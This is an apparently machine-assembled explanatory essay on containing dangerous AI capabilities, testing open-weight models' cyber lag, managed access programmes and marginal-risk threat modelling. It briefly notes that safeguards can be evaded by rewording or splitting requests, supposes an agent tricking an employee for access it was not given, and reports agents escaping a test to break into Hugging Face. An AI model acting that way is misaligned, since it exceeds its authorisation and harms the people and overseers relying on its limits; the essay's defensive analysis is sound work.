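# Measuring dangerous AI capabilities and detecting malicious use when containment may not hold

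## What containment means, and what measurement and detection add to it

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, such as translating text, writing software or answering questions in chemistry. People who want to defraud, steal or injure can use the same abilities. AI companies and governments try to prevent this by restricting who can get hold of a capable model and what it will do for them, an approach known as containment. They have also begun to measure what models can do, look for people who misuse them, and set up organisations that can keep doing both.

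### How a model reaches its users

Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, says that producing the file for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying it costs almost nothing, so the developer's choice to keep the file private or publish it strongly affects who can run the model.

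A developer that keeps the file usually offers the model as a hosted service. Users type into a website or phone app, or write software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the provider's computers run the model and return the answer. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. Because every request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can inspect the request, the answer and the intermediate reasoning that many models write first. It can also keep logs, filter answers, flag accounts or shut the system down. How closely it monitors use and how long it keeps records depend on its policy and on privacy law.

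An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. The term "open source", which people often use for such models, properly requires more, including the training code and a licence with few restrictions. Publishing weights has benefits: researchers can study the model, small firms can adapt it to a minority language, and a clinic can use it without sending patient records to another company. But the developer loses control of the model. Download sites can remove it, which Bengio and colleagues think holds back many casual wrongdoers, but existing copies keep working. A company can repair a flaw in its hosted model for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

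In some intermediate arrangements, another company stands between the developer and the user, which changes who can detect malicious use.

| How a person uses the model | Who runs it | What the developer can see | What the developer can do about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | The developer | The account, every request and every answer | Refuse, log, close the account |
| Another firm's product, built on the developer's API | The developer | Requests and answers under the firm's account, often without the person's identity | Refuse, warn the firm, cut it off |
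| Open weights on rented cloud computers | The user | Nothing, though the cloud company knows its customer | Nothing |
| Open weights on the user's own computer | The user | Nothing | Nothing |

### The forms of containment

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would materially help an attacker cause serious harm. Containment means preventing misuse by restricting who can obtain or use a model that has such capabilities. (AI researchers sometimes use the word for sealing a system off so that it cannot act on the outside world by itself, which is a different problem.)

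Securing the weights comes first, because the other restrictions on a hosted model depend on the developer still having the only copies. Criminals, insiders or foreign governments who stole the weights could remove the safeguards the developer had built in. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and they expect some of the necessary improvements, such as securing the supply of hardware, to take years.

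Staged release gives a new model to progressively larger groups so that serious problems can be noticed before they reach everyone. Vetted access reserves a model, or its riskiest functions, for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. It is meant to stop an unknown customer from getting the same tools as a hospital or a security firm.

Developers train a model to refuse individual requests that are harmful, and often add a classifier, an automated filter that labels a request, a response or an account as harmful or harmless. These measures stop people who ask outright, but they are less effective against someone who rewords a request or splits it into innocent-looking pieces. For example, a model that declines to write a fraudulent email may still write a friendly reminder from the IT department, which a fraudster could use for the same purpose. Refusals and classifiers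 are both safeguards, measures that stop or catch harmful use of a deployed model. Closing an offender's account is another safeguard, but it requires detecting the offender first.

Chip controls operate furthest from the user. They limit exports of advanced processors and require cloud companies to check who is renting them, and are meant to stop an actor from building or running its own powerful model.

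Containment also burdens people who mean no harm. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone gains access to a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces consequences while the victims seek redress. Containment acts at the start of the chain, where it tends to restrict legitimate uses along with harmful ones. If a developer forbids its model to produce any text about violence, it frustrates novelists as well as people who would misuse the text. Anderljung and Hazell prefer to act later in the chain where that works. They think restrictions on access are most justified when the possible harm is especially large, when later measures do too little alone, or when a restriction can target only the abusers. For example, a provider can watch for users who consistently produce inappropriate content and reduce their access. Containment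 therefore already relies partly on detection, and more accurate detection would reduce the burden on everyone else.

### Malicious use, accidents and models that act on their own

Malicious use, or misuse, is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The person or group responsible is called the threat actor, a term from computer security that covers anyone from a lone fraudster to an intelligence service.

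Purpose distinguishes misuse from other causes of harm, since the damage can look the same whatever the cause. Suppose a stranger obtains an employee's password. If a fraudster used a model to write the email that tricked her into revealing it, that is malicious use. If her company's support chatbot disclosed it in answer to an ordinary question because of an unintended fault, that is an accident. If an AI agent, a system that can browse, send messages and take other actions in pursuit of a goal, tricked her into revealing it because its task needed access that nobody had given it, the model acted without authorisation, and the person who set the task may not have expected it.

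These cases call for different responses. A developer can repair a faulty chatbot, and the owner of an agent can limit what it can access. A threat actor adapts to the defender's actions by rephrasing the request, opening a new account or switching to another model. Threat actors also hide their purpose, which the text of a request seldom reveals anyway. A question about a software vulnerability reads the same whether it comes from the engineer who must fix it or from an intruder. Bengio and colleagues caution that such categories overlap, as when a threat actor exploits a fault that began as an accident.

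### Why measure and detect as well

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on preparing society for the spread of AI, gives three reasons why restricting models is not enough. Capable models are getting cheaper to develop, so there are more actors to track. Safeguards fail, and some developers leave them out. Most dangerous capabilities also have good uses, so restrictions can deprive defenders of useful tools as well as attackers. Analysts disagree about how long containment can hold, but even those who expect it to last for years need a way to detect when it has failed.

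To measure a model's dangerous capabilities, testers try to find out what it could do for an attacker, either by examining the model directly or by running trials in which people attempt a task with its help. From the results, developers can learn which models need restrictions, and everyone else can learn what to prepare for. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do. The buffer is of little use if nobody measured the capability when it first appeared. Repeating the tests on open-weight models shows when the buffer has run out. Once a model that anyone can download passes them, containment of that capability has failed, whatever the leading companies do with their own systems.

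Detecting misuse means finding the people who are using models to do harm. It catches some of the misuse that restrictions fail to prevent, and shows which restrictions attackers are getting past and what they want the model for. Tests cannot provide this information. Bengio and colleagues report that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world, and that there is little systematic data on how common or severe most AI harms are.

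Another task is to build institutions: public testing bodies, channels for reporting incidents, and arrangements that let companies, police and security agencies share what they know. Each company sees only its own users, and developers cannot see what happens on private computers. Governments hold classified intelligence about threats, which AI developers cannot read. Everyone benefits from a better-prepared society, so each firm has a reason to spend less on preparation than the total benefit would justify.

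These tasks serve a larger project called adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion, where diffusion is the spread of a capability to more developers and users as it becomes cheaper to reproduce. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses cars as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept rising, and the essay credits seat belts, airbags, speed enforcement and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The comparison is encouraging, but people had decades to learn about cars, and Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence so far that the equivalent measures for AI work.

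### One phishing operation, from plan to victim

Phishing uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving away sensitive data or access. In spear phishing, the attacker writes for one particular person. In April 2026, Microsoft described a phishing campaign whose operators used generative AI to tailor their emails and had automated the attack from end to end. The campaign is a reasonable example of where measurement and detection can each help.

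THE Journal's *AI-Driven Campaign Compromises Accounts More Effectively than Traditional Phishing Attacks* (2026) reports that the operators studied their targets 10 to 15 days before the phishing attempt. By then it is late to start measuring what models can do. If testers had shown months earlier that available models could write thousands of persuasive, individually tailored emails, employers would have had a reason to stop relying on staff to notice clumsy prose, and to disable risky sign-in methods for people who never need them.

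The operators then wrote emails fitted to each victim's role. If they used a hosted model, refusals would be a weak obstacle, because a request to review an invoice looks the same whether or not the user is honest. The provider can learn more by looking across requests. It is unusual for an account to request rewrites of one message for the finance staff of two hundred unrelated firms, but a marketing agency might do something similar, so a human investigator should probably review the account before the provider closes it. If the operators had run an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer could not have seen any of these requests.

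The trick abused device-code sign-in, a genuine Microsoft feature for equipment such as televisions that lack a proper keyboard. The device displays a short code, the owner enters it on a Microsoft web page using a phone or laptop, and Microsoft gives the device access to the owner's account. The operators obtained codes for their own machines and sent them to the victims. They used thousands of short-lived servers to evade security tools that look for known signatures or patterns. An AI company would see nothing at this stage, even if its model had written every email. The mail provider, the company that rents out the servers, and Microsoft would have to detect the attack.

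IMDA's *AI-Enabled Device Code Phishing Campaign* (2026), an advisory from Singapore's telecoms regulator, describes an email that asks the recipient to log in before opening a file and leads to Microsoft's legitimate website, where the victim enters a device code. Without stealing a password, the operators receive valid authentication tokens, which are digital passes that keep a user signed in. THE Journal reports that they use these tokens to read email, map the organisation and pick out executives or finance teams. At this point an employer can still notice an unfamiliar device and cancel its access, and a bank can still hold a suspicious payment. The Singapore advisory is dated 6 April 2026, the day Microsoft published its findings, and that speed depends on existing institutions that already share information.

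It is harder to say how much the AI contributed. Microsoft had already observed device-code phishing in a February 2025 campaign, and the sign-in trick works without a language model. Measuring the AI's contribution would require comparing the operation with what the same people could have done without the model, which is the idea behind marginal risk.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes an earlier case from the model provider's side, in which the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts for using AI to support phishing and write scripts. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, names the group's targets as investment firms and the semiconductor industry in Taiwan, and mentions phishing emails in several languages. The activity overlapped with that of groups that two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, had publicly reported on. In at least one instance, the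 email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI could see what the group typed into ChatGPT, outside investigators could see what arrived in the victims' inboxes, and the address connected the two. The ban removed the group's accounts, but the group could still open others or download a model.

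## Judging how long a capability can be contained

Banning a phishing group's accounts achieves little if the group can download an equally good model the same afternoon, but much more if the nearest substitute is a year away. Other forms of containment also depend on how soon a substitute will be available. Even firm advocates of restriction expect a dangerous capability to spread eventually beyond the company that first built it. The dispute is about how long restrictions can delay that spread and how much intrusion the delay justifies.

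### The case for restriction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made an unusually thorough case for nonproliferation, a term they borrow from the control of nuclear weapons. They start with terrorist groups, which are less predictable than governments and so harder to deter with threats. They therefore think governments must limit what these groups are able to do, and propose doing so through compute security, information security and AI security.

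Compute security means keeping track of advanced AI chips. Sellers would need a licence that names each buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer had declared them. The chips could also estimate their position by timing signals from several landmarks. This method is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to tell which country a chip is in. A chip in the wrong country could then switch itself off. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium because computing power largely determines how capable a model is. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power that went into a model and its scores on standard tests.

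Information security means protecting model weights and the research ideas behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to withstand well-funded terrorists, and insiders who believe that everyone should have the technology, but they think keeping out the best intelligence services is implausible. Trying would take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They worry more about a public release than about theft by a rival power, because a release puts the model within anyone's reach. They suggest an international agreement never to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

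AI security covers the safeguards on models that the public can use. Hendrycks and colleagues want these safeguards to include refusals and filters, mandatory government testing, legal liability for developers whose models help someone do great harm, and vetted access for people with a legitimate need, such as virologists. They expect each measure to miss some misuse and rely on the others to stop it.

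They also accept that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use", but say it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

### Why the cost of a fixed capability falls

Toner's objection is based on the difference between the frontier, meaning the most advanced models of the day, and a fixed level of capability. Frontier models need more computing power every year, so a government that only wants to watch the frontier can concentrate on a few enormous data centres. But to stop terrorists, it has to keep them from a particular ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, even when the model that supplies it is two years out of date. Once somebody has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reaching it again drops quickly.

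The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year, but the rate is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the slow end, a developer with the same amount of time would need about 33,000 chips after one year and 1,200 after four. At the fast end, they would need about 1,700 after one year and fewer than 30 after two. Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that satellites can spot an undeclared data centre, but thirty chips would fit in a small office.

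Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett points out that a model which needs tens of thousands of chips to train can run on only a few. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year (*Open-weight models*).

Toner illustrates how this affects controls by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first, inspectors would watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. On this view, restriction can provide an adaptation buffer, but each additional month is harder to gain than the last.

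Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability, which she supports in moderation, or testers can recognise the capability earlier so that defenders start sooner. Her example of early recognition is the trials in which AI companies test how far their models help people make biological weapons. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

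Toner thinks Hendrycks and colleagues want to block access indefinitely, but this is hard to reconcile with their statement that nonproliferation is not permanent. Both sides want time to strengthen society's defences, but they disagree about how hard a government should push to get more of it. Hendrycks and colleagues would track every advanced chip. Toner doubts that tracking can do much against terrorists who need only a handful of chips, though she thinks it could help governments limit who trains frontier models.

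### How far governments should go

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, develop the point about invasiveness in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which objects to what they call extraordinary intervention. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who would not do the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Such measures may sometimes be right, but they need stronger justification the more of these features they have.

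Kapoor and Narayanan do not object to every restriction. They regard voluntary testing before release and export controls on chips as fairly modest. They worry about what happens once these measures have gained a few months and officials want more. The government would then have to license releases, restrict open-weight models and perhaps limit access to hosted ones. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

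They cite encryption as a precedent. The United States government put export controls on encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. This history is a fair warning about overreach, but encryption mostly helps people protect themselves. The public would not necessarily gain as much from free access to a model that could help a novice make a pathogen.

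Events in June 2026 gave the warning more weight. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration reacted to Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Early in June, the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who favour some government review, blame a lack of preparation, arguing that officials without testing capacity or agreed standards had few options besides a crackdown or acceptance.

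Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They would pay experts to find flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, since these defences work whichever model an attacker uses. They admit that resilience needs many organisations to act, with money and coordination from a federal government that may not provide either, whereas a ban needs only one office. This does not make a ban the better policy, but one should compare restriction with the resilience a government is likely to deliver rather than what it ought to deliver.

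Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the same falling costs and concludes that governments should act sooner. He wants them to keep the option to halt training of models that could cause a catastrophe, whether through misuse or the model's own actions. They could lose that option as chips spread to places nobody tracks, as training methods improve, or if somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model. Even an unreleased model would be a problem, because a state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett sees no reliable warning sign that governments are about to lose the option, so he recommends cheap preparations now, such as recording where chips go and keeping chip manufacture concentrated in a few places.

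One could accept much of this and still agree with Toner, whose argument does not cover controls on frontier training. A government could supervise next year's largest training runs while assuming that criminals will soon have last year's capabilities. The two positions conflict more sharply over research. Barnett thinks that a pause of more than a few months would probably require limits on research into making AI more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably consider such limits among the most extraordinary measures possible.

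Adaptation may also fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and geopolitical turmoil, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Someone might also discover a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no buffer. Critics of nonproliferation often treat a short buffer as an argument for resilience. It is a reason to start building resilience early, but it also leaves less time to do so.

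### How far open-weight models lag

The usual way to estimate the buffer is to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as well. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. It scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model scored 60. A lag of three or four months therefore measures how long ago closed models first reached the open model's score, and does not predict that open models will reach today's frontier in three or four months.

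Epoch AI applies a similar method to its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Other researchers have looked at hacking alone. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. The Decoder, a news site, reported an estimate by Lyptus Research. The latest figure comes from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), which uses a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests.

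| Published | Source | Capability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months on average |
| April 2026 | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Offensive cyber | 5.7 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These numbers don't show a clear trend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. AISI found that the gap in cyber had narrowed, after open-weight models from most of 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months. Lee and Barry's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but they used different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

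AISI acknowledges limits to its result. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. Its simulated networks lacked active defenders. It also warns against applying the result to other capabilities, which leaves biology without a comparable figure. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, criticizes such comparisons more generally for running every model in the same simple set-up rather than with the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

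A past lag may also be a poor guide to the next one. Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview, the early version of the model that alarmed the White House, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber capability. If open-weight developers remain six months behind the old trend, they will match Mythos Preview about thirteen months after its release. They could match it much sooner if they learn to reproduce the advance. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

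More recent evidence suggests a smaller difference for some tasks. The testing company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report from November 2026. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81% of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model completed 73%. Each attempt cost two or three dollars with the DeepSeek model and 17 to 46 dollars with the OpenAI model.

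Security agencies have begun to plan for containment to fail. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in "months, not years" (CyberScoop). Uren (2026), a security journalist, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users.

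### What defenders can finish in time

A lag of four to seven months is roughly 120 to 210 days. Suppose testers need 30 days after a closed model's release to establish that it can find serious flaws in some common kind of software, and software makers and their customers then need 90 days to find the flaws, write patches (corrections to the program) and install them. Defenders would finish 120 days after the closed model's release. If the lag is 120 days, that is the same day that anyone can download a model able to find the same flaws. If the lag is 210 days, defenders finish 90 days before such a model is available.

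These durations are only illustrative, and the answer changes a good deal with them.

| Time defenders need | 120-day lag | 210-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days to measure, 90 to patch | 0 days to spare | 90 days to spare |
| Measurement complete before release, 90 days to patch | 30 days to spare | 120 days to spare |
| 30 days to measure, 180 to patch | 90 days late | 0 days to spare |

Developers can gain a month by letting testers in before release, which takes less effort than tracking the world's chips. Slow patching can lose far more than a month, and the slowest organisations are often ones that people depend on. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026), an expert who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities as open weights remarks that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

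Patching also carries a risk, because developers of open-source software often publish a fix before the updated program reaches users, and the fix shows an attentive reader where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with such a model does not have to discover the flaws, so a model that is months behind at finding flaws may still be good enough to exploit those that defenders have just revealed. The danger is therefore greater during some of the 90 days in the sum. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some users are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening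 Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026).

A lag of several months leaves little time to build defences against biological threats. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' notice might have been enough for the defenders of important software to deal with Mythos, whereas vaccines, disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment take much longer. If a country needed two years to build those defences, a 210-day lag would cover less than a third of that time. The country would have to start work based on a forecast, well before any model had demonstrated the capability, or hope that restrictions would hold for years. The case for restriction is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, though that does not make the restrictions easier to enforce.

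### Managed access

A buffer period helps only if defenders use it, and the dangerous model itself is often their most useful tool for dealing with software flaws. Managed access, a form of vetted access, gives selected defenders such a model first. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare managed access to a quarantine, which gains time but doesn't cure anything.

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations whose software many others depend on, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code. OpenAI has argued for wider distribution with safeguards that vary by user. Its Daybreak programme gives vetted security researchers access to capable models, and in November 2026 it offered select customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security research.

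Defenders with early access have found many flaws. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* (2026). Mozilla attributes the increase partly to more capable models and partly to its own improved methods for directing them and filtering their output.

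A comparison across companies gives a more cautious estimate. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a paper on 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview through Glasswing. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join, the 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was about 40%. Anthropic chose the participants, which may already have been improving faster than other firms. The study also measured how many flaws firms disclosed, not how many computers became safer.

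A researcher in the Daybreak programme used one of OpenAI's models to find two critical flaws, together known as php2shell, in the programming language PHP. PHP runs more than two-thirds of the websites whose programming language surveyors can identify. The researcher worked with PHP's maintainers on a patch before the flaws became public. *php2shell* (2026), by the security company Hacktron, reports that days after the disclosure many people were trying to exploit the flaws, but there was no convincing public evidence that they had succeeded on a large scale. Hacktron suspects that attackers lacked good enough models. In a small test it ran, two closed models adapted a working attack to a new target within hours, and three open-weight models failed.

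But managed access has drawbacks. Ee and Kraprayoon note that it delays a model's benefits for everyone outside the chosen group and makes the developer's claims about the model hard to check. It also leaves some defenders without the tool. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* (2026), a technology executive recalls that when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face defended itself with open-weight models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable closed ones. jyn, a software developer, thinks Glasswing and Daybreak have both done a lot of good but is uneasy that the companies behind them went on to sell them as products.

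An open-weight developer can control access to a model only until it publishes the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Two weeks would hardly change the calculations above, but the delay let the partners examine the model first, and it suggests that even a company committed to open release saw some value in waiting.

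Ee and Kraprayoon think the greater danger is that defenders will waste the time containment gives them. They recall that China kept Covid-19 almost entirely out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker and too few elderly people were vaccinated, and it suffered a wave of deaths when the restrictions ended. Glasswing's members were already among the best-defended organisations in the world. A water company or a small hospital may have nobody who can operate a hacking model, and security vendors have little incentive to build products for them. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which of these organisations matter most, pay for tools that suit them, and send engineers to install those tools.

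In the autumn of 2026, software flaws were being found much faster than they were being fixed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical disclosures that people in the field had begun to call Black October, and cites a report that emergency response teams were under strain. He takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now trying to patch the internet. PHP's maintainers had a patch ready for php2shell, but Hacktron expects some affected systems to stay vulnerable for months or years because their owners cannot accept the interruption or have nobody to install the patch.

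## Setting out the threat, from an attacker's plan to a threshold

The calculations about patching assumed that testers knew which ability to look for. This is fairly easy with software flaws, because nobody can dispute a working attack on a test computer. For most other threats, somebody has to write down in advance who might attack, how a model would help them, and how much help would be too much. Otherwise a test score has no agreed meaning, and a developer that dislikes the result can decide afterwards that it was harmless.

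### From a plan to something testers can measure

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US government's standards agency, calls this description a threat profile. A profile identifies the actor, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and how the model's abilities are relevant to each task. NIST wants developers to write profiles before they train a model, based on evidence about similar models already in use. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and an intelligence service would use automated discovery of software flaws differently.

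In an invented case, an amateur with some computer skills wants to stop a regional water company's pumps for several days. The attack has four steps, and each percentage is the chance that someone who reaches a step will complete it.

| Step | Chance without a model | How a model might help | What testers could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and make a plan | 50% | Organises public information | Experts' marks for plans written with its help |
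| Get into the office network | 20% | Writes convincing emails, finds unpatched software | Share of simulated office networks entered |
| Cross to the network that controls the pumps | 2% | Explains unfamiliar equipment, or does the work itself | Share of simulated control networks reached |
| Stay unnoticed long enough to do damage | 50% | Imitates normal activity | Time before a defending team notices |

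These chances multiply to 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. Most amateurs who get into the office network fail at the crossing, because few people understand the equipment that runs pumps. A perfect planning assistant would raise the chance of success at planning from 50% to 100%, which would only double the overall chance. A model that raised the chance of crossing from 2% to 6% would triple it, even though 94 of every 100 people who reached that step would still fail. Questions about planning are easier to write and mark, but testers would learn more from testing the crossing.

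Attackers also need things that no model can supply. NIST notes that serious harm often requires physical equipment or a means of distribution, and that controls on materials may matter more than anything a developer does. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes how two researchers reversed a setting in drug-discovery software so that it favoured toxic molecules. Within hours, the software, running on a 2015 MacBook, had listed more than 40,000, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. But someone would still have had to make the substance and spread it. A profile therefore needs to cover both the design of a molecule and the steps that follow. Covering only design would exaggerate the danger, and leaving design out because production is the real obstacle would make the profile out of date as soon as production became easier.

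### Marginal risk

The expected harm from a type of attack is the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds, multiplied by the harm from each success. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to stop a water company's pumps. If each has a 0.1% chance of success, one succeeds in an average year. If a model raises that chance to 0.3%, three succeed on average. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds, which here is two extra successful attacks a year.

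Now suppose water companies install equipment that halves every attacker's chance of success. The expected number of attacks falls from 3 a year to 1.5. Without the model it would have fallen to 0.5, so the model's marginal risk is now one attack a year rather than two. The public is still worse off than before the model and the equipment arrived, when one attack a year was expected. To return to that level, the equipment would have to cut the chance of success by two-thirds. If even one attack would be a disaster, the chance of at least one is more informative than the average. Assuming the attempts are independent, that chance is 63% before either arrived, 95% with the model alone, and 78% with both.

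The number of attempts may change as well. If the model encouraged another 1,000 people to try, the expected number of attacks without the new equipment would be six. Tests of the model would not reveal this, because the extra attacks come from people who would not otherwise have tried.

The phrase "without it" also needs a definition. Suppose last year's model raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and this year's raises it to 0.3%. The new model adds one attack a year compared with last year's model, and two compared with no model. If every developer used its previous model as the baseline, each could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total kept rising. NIST tells developers to compare a model with the tools attackers already have, including existing models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures the help a novice gets in making biological or chemical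 weapons against the tools available in 2021, so its baseline stays fixed. The choice of baseline should depend on the decision it informs. If anyone can download last year's model, withholding the new one prevents only one attack a year, but a government deciding how much to spend on protecting water companies needs to count both added attacks.

Each term needs different evidence. Police, intelligence agencies and providers that investigate accounts can help estimate how many people try. Past attacks show how often amateurs succeed unaided and how much damage they do. Tests of the model alone may establish that it doesn't help with a particular step, and trials with people estimate how much it raises their chances of success. Exercises at water companies can measure the effect of a defence. Red-teamers, experts who try to defeat a developer's safeguards, show how many attackers would get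 the model's help. If safeguards kept that help from 800 of the 1,000 attackers, the expected number of attacks would be 1.4, with 0.6 from the 200 who got help and 0.8 from the 800 who didn't. The number of attempts is usually the least certain term. Testers could measure a threefold increase in success precisely and still be wrong about the expected harm by a factor of ten, because nobody knows whether 100 people or 1,000 will try.

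### Choosing where to intervene

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which an attacker gains a capability, causes harm and then faces a response. This gives developers a reason to act early even when they can't stop the attacker. A provider that keeps a record of its model's outputs may fail to prevent a crime but still help the police trace the culprit. Such measures have little effect on honest users, apart from some loss of privacy.

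*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides the chain more finely, into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and eventual impact. Restrictions on models act on development and diffusion. The paper groups measures that act on the later stages into avoiding, defending against and remedying harm. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive. A water company could keep its engineers' names off its website, and a government could prosecute attackers. Punishment comes after the crime, but the paper counts it as avoidance because the threat of it deters people. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example by requiring a second employee to approve changes to the pumps. Remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, for instance if staff can work the valves by hand and the company has tankers ready to deliver water.

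These categories correspond roughly to the terms of the sum. Avoidance mainly reduces attempts, defence reduces the chance of success, and remedy reduces the harm per success. Officials can therefore compare seemingly unrelated measures. Tankers that halved the damage from each attack would reduce expected harm as much as equipment that halved the number of successful attacks. The tankers would also help after a flood. The paper recommends checking whether each defence works once it is installed, then reassessing the remaining risk, since the models will have changed in the meantime.

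Restrictions on a model, unlike tankers, get in the way of honest users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff and estimate it by multiplying two ratios:

- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
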